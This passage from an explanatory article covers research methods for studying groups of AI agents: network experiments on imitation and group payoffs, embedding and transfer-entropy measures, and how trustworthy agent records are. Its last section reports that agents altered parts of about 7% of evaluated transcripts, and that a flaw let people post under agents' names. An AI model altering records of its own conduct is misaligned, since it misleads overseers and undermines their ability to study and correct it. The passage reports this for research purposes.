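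In one part of the study, Ilami and Heydari assigned between 0 and 90 links at random, with 90 meaning that every agent observed all nine others. In every game, an agent's changes of action were related to the earlier actions of the agents it observed, even after accounting for the trend in the whole group. In five games, agents imitated those they observed. In the sixth, where they did better by spreading out, they avoided doing the same thing as those they observed.

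The effect of adding links depended on the game. In three games, the choices that attracted each agent were broadly good for the group, and adding links tended to raise the group's total payoff or leave it unchanged. In the other three, agents could gain at the group's expense, and adding links tended to lower the total. The group did best with no links in one of these, a public-goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions but each agent does better by leaving others to contribute.

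The pattern across games is weaker evidence than the effects within them. With six games in two groups of three, chance alone would put the three highest correlations in the predicted group one time in 20. Ilami and Heydari also describe one of the three games with conflicting interests as a hybrid, and moving it to the other group would make the separation imperfect.

Four arrangements of 40 links produced similar results when individual and group interests were aligned. When those interests conflicted, the group did worst with two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge, probably because harmful behaviour became established within a cluster.

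Random assignment rules out the possibility that similar agents chose to observe one another, a problem with data from Twitter. Virtual reality gives researchers comparable control over what one locust sees, but not over every link in a living group. The trade-off for this control was that all 1,080 runs used one small model, so the results may differ for larger models or for groups whose members are not identical.

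### When actions are words

A fish's heading is a single angle, but an agent's message can contain a fact, a threat, a joke or an instruction to ignore someone else. Li and colleagues converted posts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Comparing embeddings can miss important changes, such as an agent switching from supporting a plan to opposing it, because the agent may still write about the plan in much the same words.

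*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) estimated transfer entropy from agent traces, where hidden causes can be as misleading as they are in animal tracks. For text, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) proposed measuring how much better a language model predicts one speaker's next message when it is also given the other speaker's earlier messages.

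In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the measure averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 in the opposite direction. This fits their roles, but a message can make the reply easier to predict without persuading anyone, as a question such as "Which charity do you prefer?" does. The measure was lower when persuaders told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean the stories were unpersuasive.

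### Who controls the record?

A camera above a tank can lose track of a fish, but the fish can't alter the recording. Moltbook's records are less secure. Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found a security flaw that let people post as any agent, so a comment under an agent's name may not have come from that agent. About 39% of the comments in Li's data had no author's name.

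Agents may also alter records themselves. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Such changes are more worrying than ordinary measurement errors because they may be concentrated in the behaviour that researchers most want to study. Tracking errors can also depend on behaviour, for instance when fish bunch together, but the fish are not trying to hide what they did. The best protection is a second record that the agents cannot change. The history of the wiki agents is unusually complete because researchers recovered the agents' edits from the operator's server logs, including edits to pages that a moderator had deleted.
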